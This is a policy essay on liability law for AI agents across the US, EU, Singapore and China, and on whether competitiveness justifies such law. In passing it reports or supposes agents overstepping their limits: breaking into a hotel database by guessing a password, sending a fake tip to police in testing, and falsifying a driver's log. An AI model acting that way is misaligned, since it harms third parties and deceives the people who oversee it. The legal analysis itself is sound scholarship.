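Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the hotel with the corrupted booking database were in California, the travel agency, the software firm and the developer couldn't use that defense against its lawsuit.

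The law doesn't make any of them liable, though. The hotel would still have to prove its case, and the companies could still argue about causation and the hotel's own carelessness with its password. They couldn't defend themselves by saying the agent did it, but they could argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, which may work nearly as well. Assemblymember Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, wanted to stop companies from escaping responsibility by blaming their software, so her argument was about accountability rather than national competitiveness.

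Utah passed a narrower rule in 2024. A company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would bar the same defense as part of the institute's push for strict liability.

A much older law comes closer to the Strategy's reasoning. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted since 1999, provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed their actions. This answers part of Mowshowitz's question about the hatchback. If the owner's agent accepts a $4,200 offer from a buyer's agent, the owner can't escape the sale just because no person took part. It is less clear what happens if the agent ignored his instructions. The drafters assumed agents would stay within their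 programming, but they foresaw that agents might one day act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

Courts must interpret the act to make electronic transactions easier and support their continued growth. American legislators have therefore already passed a law on software agents to speed up the adoption of a technology. The law removed a doubt about whether contracts were valid and imposed no new duty of care, and the legislators were thinking of online commerce rather than rival nations.

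### From a race with China to "no liability shield"

The Trump administration at first treated most AI rules as a handicap. Its July 2025 action plan presented AI as a race for global dominance, mainly against China, and called for removing rules that slow American companies (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

In March 2026, the White House applied similar thinking to liability. In its policy framework, it recommended that Congress avoid open-ended liability rules and that developers not be responsible when someone else misuses their tools, The Fulcrum reports. This is nearly the opposite of the Strategy's proposal to presume that developers are partly responsible for grave misuse, though both are meant to make the United States stronger.

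Two directives in June were closer to the Strategy. An executive order lets developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release. A memorandum told national security agencies to adopt AI faster but also to test it rigorously, partly to protect American soldiers. According to Klare, the memorandum also bans the use of advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of US citizens. O'Keefe and colleagues want this kind of limit for government agents, but the ban binds the officials who use AI, so an agent that carried out an unlawful search would not be breaking any duty of its own.

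Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on September 15, telling the House Financial Services Committee that the best way to make AI safe is to hold its creators liable (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Six days later, he told CNBC that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield". He objected to companies warning of a 10% chance of extinction and then asking the government to take responsibility for it. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him calling such an arrangement "good business for them, bad business for the American people."

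Bessent's reason was that the people who create a risk should bear it, not that liability would make the United States more competitive. He also pointed out that the companies could slow down whenever they wanted. His calm in saying this suggests he did not think liability would make the United States lose its lead.

Companies have also asked for different kinds of exemption. Days before the testimony, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that leading developers could discuss safety together. Such a waiver would protect companies that agree to slow down, but it would not stop the hotel from suing over its database.

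Other proposals would limit victims' claims. Wright reports that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would exempt developers from liability for "critical harms" from their models, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a smaller exemption in 2025, which would protect developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its main design specifications and a model card, which summarizes what the model can and can't do (PYMNTS). These disclosures would at least give buyers some of the information they need to tell good products from bad ones.

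Rejecting an exemption doesn't fill any gaps in the law. According to Eastland, Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But the federal hacking statute requires intent, so this policy would leave the hotel with the same weak claim.

The administration has since tried to make more use of current law. On 9 October, its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It threatened consequences if they didn't, but didn't say what they would be, which makes the threat less convincing. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, Stanciuc reports.

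### The order and accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An industry accord released the same day matters more for liability. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight.

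The companies also committed to developing AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". This is close to the Strategy's reasoning, except that companies would build the trust themselves, without a legal requirement. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

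Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means it isn't legally binding. Still, if a company publicly promises to audit its models and then doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission or a state could accuse it of deceiving its customers. This would do little for a victim like the hotel, which was never a customer.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. The next day, Senator Andy Kim warned that voluntary commitments could turn out to be "empty declarations", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

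### The Senate hearing and the hacking bill

Kim was speaking at a Senate subcommittee hearing on agents that break into computer systems. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted companies to be liable for agents they design recklessly. Most of his Republican colleagues put more weight on China. Rick Scott said the country had to "continue to be competitive with AI", and Joni Ernst said she didn't want to fall behind China.

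In the quoted remarks, neither senator explained how making companies pay for break-ins would help China. Ernst also spoke of fears about the technology, so she was warning against slowing down more than arguing against liability itself. Still, in the main Senate debate on who should be responsible for rogue agents, competitiveness was a reason to hold back on liability.

One witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, used China as an argument for restricting American developers. He runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and suggested requiring developers to devote fewer resources to AI that improves itself. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports his view that this could also slow China's most advanced AI. If he is right, a rule that slows American companies would not necessarily end the country's lead, though he was discussing limits on research,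 not liability.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended letting people harmed by an agent's cyberattack sue its developer and deployer under the federal hacking statute. He also recommended making both strictly liable for serious injuries or deaths.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the hacking statute so that companies could be liable without intending a break-in. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that an operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking, and that a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

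Under these legal tests, the travel agency would probably escape liability, since nobody there suspected that its agent would guess a password. The developer would be in a worse position, because its own hacking tests would make it hard to deny knowing what the agent could do. The case would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, so the bill is a form of negligence law with criminal penalties.

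The sponsors' reasons are about safety and punishment. Hawley expects liability to make companies take more care, and Murphy wants executives to face the possibility of prison. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* similarly reports the senators' argument that liability would create a stronger incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The bill is not yet law, and reports differ on whether the senators have formally introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they have, while LaCasse writes that they plan to.

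### Other bills on liability and agents

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) on 7 October. The draft is a text for comment and not yet a bill before Congress. Its stated purpose is to help victims recover their losses. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents harm them. Developers could be liable even if they took reasonable care, so this would help the hotel more than the Hawley-Murphy bill would, because the hotel wouldn't have to find a missing safeguard.

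The bill that most openly links liability with competitiveness is the older *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025. It covers all AI systems, and the first title of the Senate Judiciary Committee's published text is headed "Aligning incentives for safety, innovation and United States competitiveness". The bill would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for defective designs and for failing to warn users. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Individuals, groups of victims and state attorneys general could sue.

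The sponsors' reasoning supports a weaker claim than the heading suggests. In their summary for the Senate Judiciary Committee, they argue that liability will lead companies to make products that are safe as well as innovative and competitive. The Strategy makes a stronger claim than this, that the right law would make the country more competitive, whereas the sponsors argue only that safety needn't come at the expense of innovation. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, Durbin also told companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly".

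One part of the bill does bear on competition between countries. It would require foreign providers of AI systems to register an agent (here, a human or company) in the United States. This would presumably make them easier to sue, so American companies would be less likely to face costs that their foreign rivals avoid.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would put a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). This resembles the Strategy's duty of reasonable care, except that companies would clearly owe it. The draft may not match the president's policy despite its name, because the White House framework published the same month warned Congress against open-ended liability.

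Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a June 2026 draft, is the nearest equivalent to the Strategy's duty of loyalty. It would require agents to act in their users' best interest. Warner also invokes competition, but between companies rather than countries. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026) says customers need real choices so that a few large firms don't dominate the market. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) likewise describes the aims as innovation, accountability and competition in the market for agents.

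Two bills would instead help people stop misbehaving agents. A bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would require developers to build in a way to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act would set federal standards to help businesses and agencies detect and stop dangerous agents on their own networks, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The sponsors of both bills cite safety and security as their reasons.

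Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Federal attempts to override state law

AB 316 could be short-lived if Congress or the White House overrides state AI laws. In 2025, the House passed a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI rules, including those on liability, for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

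Trump then signed an order in December 2025 that seeks to keep states from regulating AI, partly by withholding federal funds. Competitiveness is an explicit reason for the order, which presents differing state laws as a threat to American dominance in AI. Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz proposed repealing it. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Murphy's office, quotes Murphy accusing Trump of caring only about the profits of his friends in the AI industry.

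In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a more balanced proposal that would override certain state AI laws for three years and set federal requirements in their place. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and accept outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

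DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the sponsors' main reason for a single national rule is that companies build AI in one state and people use it in all 50. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Trahan as adding that the draft would position the United States "to set the global standard on AI". This is close to the Council on Foreign Relations' argument that the first country with trusted standards could set them for everyone else. Trahan cited national leadership to support audits and safety plans, but four months later she presented her liability draft as help for victims.

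A June note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, reports that many observers expected the draft to fail because parts of the industry and some members of Congress opposed it.

Uniform law could make costs more predictable for the restaurant chain, which might operate in a dozen states. But that benefit depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress overrode AB 316 and put nothing in its place, the chain and its software supplier would again not know whether a court would accept the defense that the agent acted on its own.

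### The European Union proposes a liability law and withdraws it

The European Commission has made the trust argument more explicitly than any American bill has. In September 2022, it proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to win. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. If the victim proved the defendant was at fault, the court could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

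The Commission's explanatory memorandum supported this with a 2020 survey of European companies. It found that liability was among the three biggest barriers to AI use, and that 43% of companies planning to use AI but not yet using it named liability as an external obstacle. The Commission estimated that common rules would add about €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, a tiny gain for an economy of more than €15 trillion. The Strategy made essentially the same argument two and a half years later.

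In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive, and it formally did so that October. Its official reason was that the EU's governments and parliament were unlikely to agree on it. But it made the announcement in a work programme largely about simplifying rules and making Europe more competitive. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the *Financial Times* that the EU was cutting red tape to become more competitive, and denied that it was giving in to American pressure.

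The Commission first proposed the directive partly to increase AI adoption, then dropped it while trying to make Europe more competitive. It produced no evidence in between that its original reasoning had been wrong. The lack of agreement was probably a real obstacle, since member states had doubted that they needed the directive alongside another new liability law.

That other law is the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question American courts have yet to settle. Makers are strictly liable when a defective product injures someone, damages private property or destroys private data. If technical complexity would make a defect too hard for the victim to prove, a court can presume one as long as the victim shows it is likely. A maker can't escape liability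 just because its system learned the dangerous behaviour after the sale, if the maker still controlled the system.

The revised directive could help the bakery's customer with the nut allergy, because she was injured and could treat the agent as a product. It could not help the hotel, because only individuals can claim and it doesn't cover data or property used exclusively for business. The withdrawn directive would have let companies claim too, where national law recognised their loss, so businesses harmed by someone else's agent lost the most when the Commission withdrew it. The revised directive's stated aims are to keep the single market working well and to protect consumers. It mentions distorted competition, but only between companies inside the EU.

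Several members of the European Parliament raised this gap again in October 2026, after the hacking incidents involving American models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that they were concerned that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies' experiments cause harm. Brando Benifei, who also appeared in the programme, is one of the members calling for new liability legislation.

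Virkkunen disagreed, saying at an AI summit in Dublin that month that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. The act puts duties on companies that develop and deploy AI. Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. Uuk mentioned reports that the office had sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. However, fines go to public funds, so they would not pay for repairs to the hotel's database.

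European officials in Dublin linked safe and trusted AI to resilience and "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. This argument about Europe's position in the world resembles the Strategy's, but so far the Commission has used it to defend existing European law.

### Singapore and China

Singapore has the most detailed official guidance written for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access, test it before use, introduce it gradually, and have a person approve important steps such as irreversible payments. It also recommends giving each agent an identity that links it to a supervising agent, a person or a department. These identities closely resemble the Strategy's identifiers, but they are mainly meant to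 help an organisation keep track of its own agents.

The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible under ordinary law for what their agents do. The authority justifies it by saying that safeguards let people enjoy the benefits of agents with confidence while leaving room for innovation. Singapore shares the Strategy's emphasis on trust and adoption, but relies on advice to companies instead of a new legal duty. A bakery that ignored the advice would not break any rule, though a court might later treat the framework as evidence of what reasonable care involves.

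China's government combines binding rules with adoption targets. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, make companies that offer these services to the public responsible for the content they generate. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures don't apply to a company that develops or uses AI without offering it to the public in China, so a haulage company's internal scheduling agent would fall outside them.

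The measures officially aim to promote the healthy development of AI and to protect national security and the public interest, giving development and security equal weight. In August 2025, China's State Council also set a target for new smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It expects to meet this target largely through industrial policy, not liability law.

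In a case reported in January 2026, a chatbot gave a user false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. China's Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim, holding that an AI system is not a legal person and that its promise did not bind the company. The court also required proof of fault, because it considered the chatbot a service and not a product. A German court ruled less favourably for Google over its AI summaries, which suggests that the law AI companies face in China is neither uniformly stricter nor uniformly looser than elsewhere.

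China, which some senators cite as a reason to avoid regulation, itself regulates AI heavily in some respects. But its rules are aimed much more at controlling content than at compensating victims, so they provide little evidence about how liability affects adoption.

### Where competitiveness came in

The table groups the main measures by the reasons governments gave for them. "Not a main reason" means that governments publicly justified the measure mainly on other grounds, such as safety or help for victims.

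| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 | National competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and some deployers | Bill | For, in a heading |
| Great American AI Act | Large developers; overrides some state laws | Draft | For, as setting a global standard |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Organisations that use agents | Voluntary guidance | For, as trust and adoption |
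| China's generative AI measures | Providers of public services | In force | For, as development alongside security |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Providers and users of AI | Withdrawn in 2025 | For in 2022, against in 2025 |
| White House framework of March 2026 | Future federal law | Proposal | Against open-ended liability |
| Order of December 2025 | States | Signed | Against state rules |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | Voluntary | Trust, but without new law |
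| California's AB 316 | Developers, modifiers and users | In force | Not a main reason |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Bill announced | Not a main reason |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Draft | Not a main reason |
| AI AGENT Act | Providers of agents | Draft | Only competition between companies |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of software and other products | Applies from 9 December | Only competition within the EU |

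The measures meant most directly to help people harmed by agents are in the lower half of the table. Their sponsors argue that someone should pay for the damage, but do not claim that this would strengthen the country. Policymakers more often cite competitiveness as a reason for broad standards, voluntary guidance or a single national rule. This fits a little awkwardly with the Strategy's case for competitiveness, which centres on duties and accountability.

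### Does any law bind the agent itself?

These measures bind the companies and officials who build, sell or use AI agents, and none gives an agent an enforceable duty of its own. Warner's draft comes closest in its wording, since it requires the agent itself to act in the user's interest. But if a booking agent steered a traveller to a worse hotel for a commission, the law would still have to be enforced against the company that provided the agent.

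Idaho and Utah have ruled out legal personhood for AI, and the Hangzhou court reached the same view. These laws therefore have no counterpart to O'Keefe and colleagues' "legal actor", which has duties but no rights. The Strategy's duties don't require that status. California's AB 316 currently only bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but the state could add the Strategy's duties to it by specifying what an agent must do and making its developer or user liable when it doesn't.

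## Is competitiveness a sound reason for agent law?

California could add such duties to AB 316 for reasons unrelated to other countries. The reason still matters because it affects what legislators put into a law, which exceptions they allow, and what evidence would persuade them to repeal it.

### What the reason has going for it

The competitiveness argument may win votes from legislators whom safety arguments don't persuade. A senator who finds talk of AI catastrophe absurd can still want banks and hospitals to use agents. That senator can support identifiers and a duty of care because they might help with this, without agreeing with Hendrycks and colleagues about superintelligence.

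Politicians have used this tactic before. In *Competitiveness*, the economist Paul Krugman (1994) recalls that American leaders in the 1950s used an exaggerated fear of the Soviet Union to justify building motorways and improving science education. He admits to using the language of competitiveness for good causes himself, but he came to think it backfires. The same fear also led to spending on bomb shelters, and Krugman complains that economists who used the language of competitiveness lent their credibility to bad policies.

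*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The senators who worried about China used competitiveness in roughly this way, as did the European Commission when it dropped its liability directive. An advocate who argues for liability on the same grounds may persuade some sceptics, but also accepts a standard that opponents of liability already know how to use.

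Concern about competitiveness also leads legislators to consider costs. Requiring a person to spend four minutes approving each of the restaurant chain's orders would cancel out all the savings from using the agent, and a legislator thinking only about safety might still vote for it. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also lead legislators to reject the rule, even if they ignored rival nations.

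A more distinctive argument is that handling AI accidents well could make a country stronger. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, expects AI agents to cause what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", failures that are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems despite conventional safety devices. A country should therefore care about AI's benefits minus the damage from accidents. The first country to build very advanced AI could fall behind one that got it later but had fewer or less damaging accidents.

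Suppose AI brings a country $100 billion a year in benefits and causes $90 billion a year in damage, for a net gain of $10 billion. A rival starts five years later, when the leader is $50 billion ahead. It gets the same benefits, but its accidents cost 5% less. The rival therefore gains $14.5 billion a year, $4.5 billion more than the leader, and overtakes it after about 11 years. Jackson's illustration uses the same 5% advantage but not these amounts.

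The result depends heavily on accidents costing nearly as much as AI is worth. If they cost only $10 billion a year, the rival would gain $0.5 billion a year on the leader and need 900 years to catch up. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less when AI's benefits far exceed its costs, and he considers this a hedge against an uncertain future rather than a forecast.

His argument also supports many measures besides law. He suggests that people keep some money in an account their agent can't reach, and that firms limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour. He leaves open whether regulation or the market should drive these. The best case for a legal duty comes from a problem he takes from research on terrorism after 2001. In a connected economy, a firm may see little point in protecting itself if a careless neighbour can still bring it down. The hotel can change its default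 password, but it can't make the travel agency supervise its agent. A duty that binds both would give each more reason to take care.

Jackson found that the American, Chinese and European AI strategies all include measures against risk but mostly don't treat these measures as a source of national advantage. The Strategy comes closer to treating them that way, since it calls for adoption to be prudent as well as rapid.

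### Would weak law sometimes pay better?

Competitiveness is a reason for agent law only as long as agent law makes the country stronger. If a country could gain more by abolishing the hotel's right to sue, anyone who supports liability only for the sake of competitiveness should support abolishing that right.

Someone concerned only with competitiveness might have to drop a rule that protected people very well, if it made the country less competitive. Every practical argument depends on the facts, and a safety campaigner would also drop a rule that turned out to make agents more dangerous, but only because it failed to protect people. A better defense of the competitiveness argument is that protective rules will seldom have to be dropped, because weak law seldom makes a country more competitive. Research on other kinds of regulation gives this defense some support, though less than its proponents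 claim.

The Porter hypothesis, named after the business scholar Michael Porter, holds that strict environmental rules can make a country more competitive by encouraging innovation. Farber, Downing and Taylor's *How Can Environmental Regulation Impact Markets and Trade Patterns?* contrasts it with the pollution haven hypothesis, which predicts that dirty industries will move to countries with laxer rules. Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed rules lead firms to innovate in ways that partly offset the cost of compliance, and sometimes more than offset it.

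The evidence that rules encourage innovation is fairly good. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. But a firm can invent a cleaner process and still end up poorer. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) describes a 2008 study by Lanoie and colleagues, which found that regulation raised firms' research spending but had a negative overall effect on their business performance.

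*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) reviewed more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common finding was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely for whole countries, states or regions than for single firms or industries, which suits the Strategy's focus on national strength. Country-level results can still vary. *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness* (Mansouri and Tounsi, 2026) found that environmental taxes raised productivity and research spending in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones, while public spending on the environment lowered productivity in both.

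Abiri applies the Porter hypothesis to AI and concludes that the trade-off between regulation and innovation is largely illusory. These studies make it unlikely that moderate rules would ruin an industry, but they don't show that rules usually help one, so they don't support a conclusion that strong. Abiri also cites Britain's financial regulator, which lets firms test new products under its supervision. Firms that took part raised about 15% more funding. This is good evidence for having a helpful regulator but not for imposing stricter duties, since the firms were getting advice and a place to experiment. Rules can also delay products. In Abiri's account of China, Baidu's chatbot had to wait about six months for a mandatory security assessment.

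An obvious objection to the Porter hypothesis is that a firm shouldn't need a law to make it install a safeguard that saves more than it costs. With agents, one good answer is Akerlof's lemons problem, in which buyers won't pay extra for a safeguard they can't see. A law that requires the safeguard can then benefit both the developer and its customers. But a safeguard that protects only strangers, such as the hotel, may be worth having and still never earn the developer any money.

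### Is there a race to the bottom?

Many people fear that countries will weaken their laws one after another to attract companies, until all are worse off than if they had kept the laws. The legal scholar Peter Swire defended a similar fear, arguing that competition between American states would probably cause significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards.

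Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) are more sceptical. Their paper *Regulatory Races* surveys research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. For a race to occur, companies have to move because of differences in regulation, and governments have to write their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions rarely hold. When laws become more alike, it is more often because governments deliberately harmonise them or imitate one another.

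Liability for agents seems even less likely than pollution rules to cause such a race. A factory can escape a country's emission limits by moving abroad, but courts often apply the law of the place where an injury happened. A Californian hotel could still sue a developer that moved its headquarters from California to Dubai. Even so, legislators might weaken the law because they wrongly fear that developers will leave.

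Companies can also race to the bottom on safety within one country, and here the case for agent law is much stronger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI developers with drug companies, which compete intensely but rarely cut corners on safety, because they could lose regulatory approval, their reputation and a great deal of money in court. AI developers face much weaker pressures of this kind. In a mild example of how competition can affect safety, Anthropic released the more usable of two models despite its slightly worse alignment scores.

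Developers might agree on a minimum standard themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, quotes one who suggests that developers form a jointly owned insurance company, police one another through it and set minimum standards for the industry. This could work for companies that expect to pay for accidents, but a company that can leave its victims with the loss has little reason to join, so the arrangement would probably depend on liability law.

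### What if rivals copy the law?

Suppose the United States passes an excellent agent law, adoption rises, and China, the EU and Japan pass much the same law two years later. All of them gain, which is a good reason to pass the law. But none is much further ahead of the others than before, so the law is hardly a competitive advantage.

Krugman argues that one country's prosperity can benefit another because countries trade with each other. When Europe prospers, it becomes a better customer for American goods and a better supplier of goods to Americans. Coca-Cola and Pepsi, by contrast, are almost pure rivals, because a sale for one is usually a lost sale for the other.

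He checked this against American data. If foreign competition were making Americans poorer, their purchasing power would grow more slowly than their output, because they would have to sell their exports ever more cheaply. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour worked grew by 1.85% a year and purchasing power by 1.87%. From 1973 to 1990, the rates were 0.73% and 0.65%. Living standards had nearly stopped rising, but 91% of the slowdown came from lower productivity growth at home.

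On this view, if the restaurant chain saves $5,000 a year with an agent, Americans gain the $5,000 whether or not restaurants in Shanghai save as much. Most of what the Strategy calls economic competitiveness would just be productivity.

ITIF (2011), a think tank that studies technology policy, called Krugman's view misguided. It pointed to the loss of ten million American manufacturing jobs and to its own ranking, which put the United States last of 40 countries and regions for progress in innovation competitiveness over the previous decade. The job losses were a serious problem, but a low ranking for progress shows only that others improved faster, not that their improvement made Americans poorer.

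Krugman's concession helps the Strategy more. He accepts that countries compete for status and power, and that faster-growing ones rise in political rank. Hendrycks and colleagues are writing about national security, where relative strength matters. Doubling the strength of its army makes a country no safer if its enemy does the same. So Krugman's criticism applies to the bakery and the restaurant chain but much less to military agents, which ordinary liability law restrains least.

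It is also unclear how quickly rivals could copy a good law. A legislature can copy the text quickly, but the court decisions that show companies what reasonable care means and the claims data that insurers use to set premiums take years to build up. However, *The Race to the Middle*, an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues that American states tend to converge on mainstream rules, partly because companies want rules they already know and partly because compatible rules are more useful to everyone. If countries behave similarly, a successful agent law would spread, and the country that wrote it would have only a temporary lead. A lead in the technology may not last long either. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

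*The ‘dangerous obsession’ with cost competitiveness* argues, in another reply to Krugman, that politicians never meant quite what he assumed. The danger in its title is competing on cost, not competitiveness as such. The same distinction applies to liability, which is just another expense to a government that wants its AI companies to be the cheapest, but might be worth paying for if the government wants them to sell products that foreign hospitals will trust.

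### Trust without trustworthy agents

A government can raise trust in AI agents without making them any better. It could run an advertising campaign, or let developers put an official badge on any agent that passes an easy test. This might attract more users, which would count as success if the number of users were all that mattered. But the badge could mislead those users, just as a badge on a used car might persuade someone to pay full price for one with a failing gearbox.

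The usual reply is that misplaced trust doesn't last. One well-publicised disaster could turn the public against agents for years, so a country that wants lasting adoption needs agents that deserve trust. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites an expert who expects developers to want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash it would cause.

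This reply is convincing for failures that people notice, but it works badly for harms that are hard to trace, where victims most need help from the law. If the haulage company's agent falsifies a driver's log and nothing goes wrong that night, nobody loses confidence in agents. Over a thousand such nights, some tired drivers will crash, and investigators may never connect the crashes to the software.

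Jackson reaches almost the opposite conclusion about trust. He wants people to "trust but verify" what AI tells them, and to be as careful about giving an agent access to their data as they would be with a stranger who might be unreliable. He thinks this scepticism helps make a country resilient. It would probably also slow adoption a little. Using agents widely and using them cautiously can both strengthen a country, so a law that simply maximised trust could do harm.

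### Do the victims count?

The hotel's $80,000 loss matters to the competitiveness argument even if it doesn't frighten other businesses away from agents, because a sensible measure of national strength would subtract it. Jackson takes this approach to net benefits, counting the damage that one firm's AI does to others.

The argument leaves out who pays. If the developer pays the hotel $80,000, the country is no stronger unless the payment makes developers more careful in future. Jackson says he ignores how gains and losses fall on different people within a country. Competitiveness is therefore a reason for a government to prevent the break-in, but not in itself a reason to compensate the hotel afterwards. Losses that barely affect the economy, such as a couple's ruined wedding, also count for little under this argument, and losses abroad count only if they damage trade or diplomatic relations.

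### Agents from abroad

A national legal duty is hard to enforce against an unknown person running an agent on a foreign server, who may have downloaded the model for free and removed its safeguards. If the agent breaks into a hotel's database, the hotel may have a strong claim under American law but be unable to find the person to sue. American developers would still have to pay for safeguards that this person did without.

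The law can still reach the businesses that deal with the agent. It could require banks, online marketplaces and booking sites to refuse agents without a valid identifier. It could also make foreign companies follow the same rules as American ones when they sell to American customers, as the AI LEAD Act tries to do by making them register a representative in the United States. These measures help against agents that make purchases but not against those that only guess passwords, so the hotel still needs good security. Jackson's resilience argument is strongest here, because limiting how fast outside agents can act protects the hotel whichever country they come from.

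Identifiers also work poorly across borders unless countries recognise one another's. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a warning that standards for digital identity and AI governance are diverging, which makes it harder for systems that use agents from different camps to work together and trust one another. If a Chinese cake-tin supplier's agent can't read an American identifier, the bakery may lose a good supplier. Getting the benefits of agent law could therefore require cooperation with the countries the law is supposed to help the United States outcompete.

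### Adoption and the rivalry it may feed

Rapid adoption, especially by the armed forces, could alarm a rival and encourage it to build faster, which the deterrence part of the Strategy is meant to prevent. An article in Lawfare argues that the idea of an AI race is wrong because there is no finish line, knowledge leaks, and a country that moves ahead often helps its competitors catch up.

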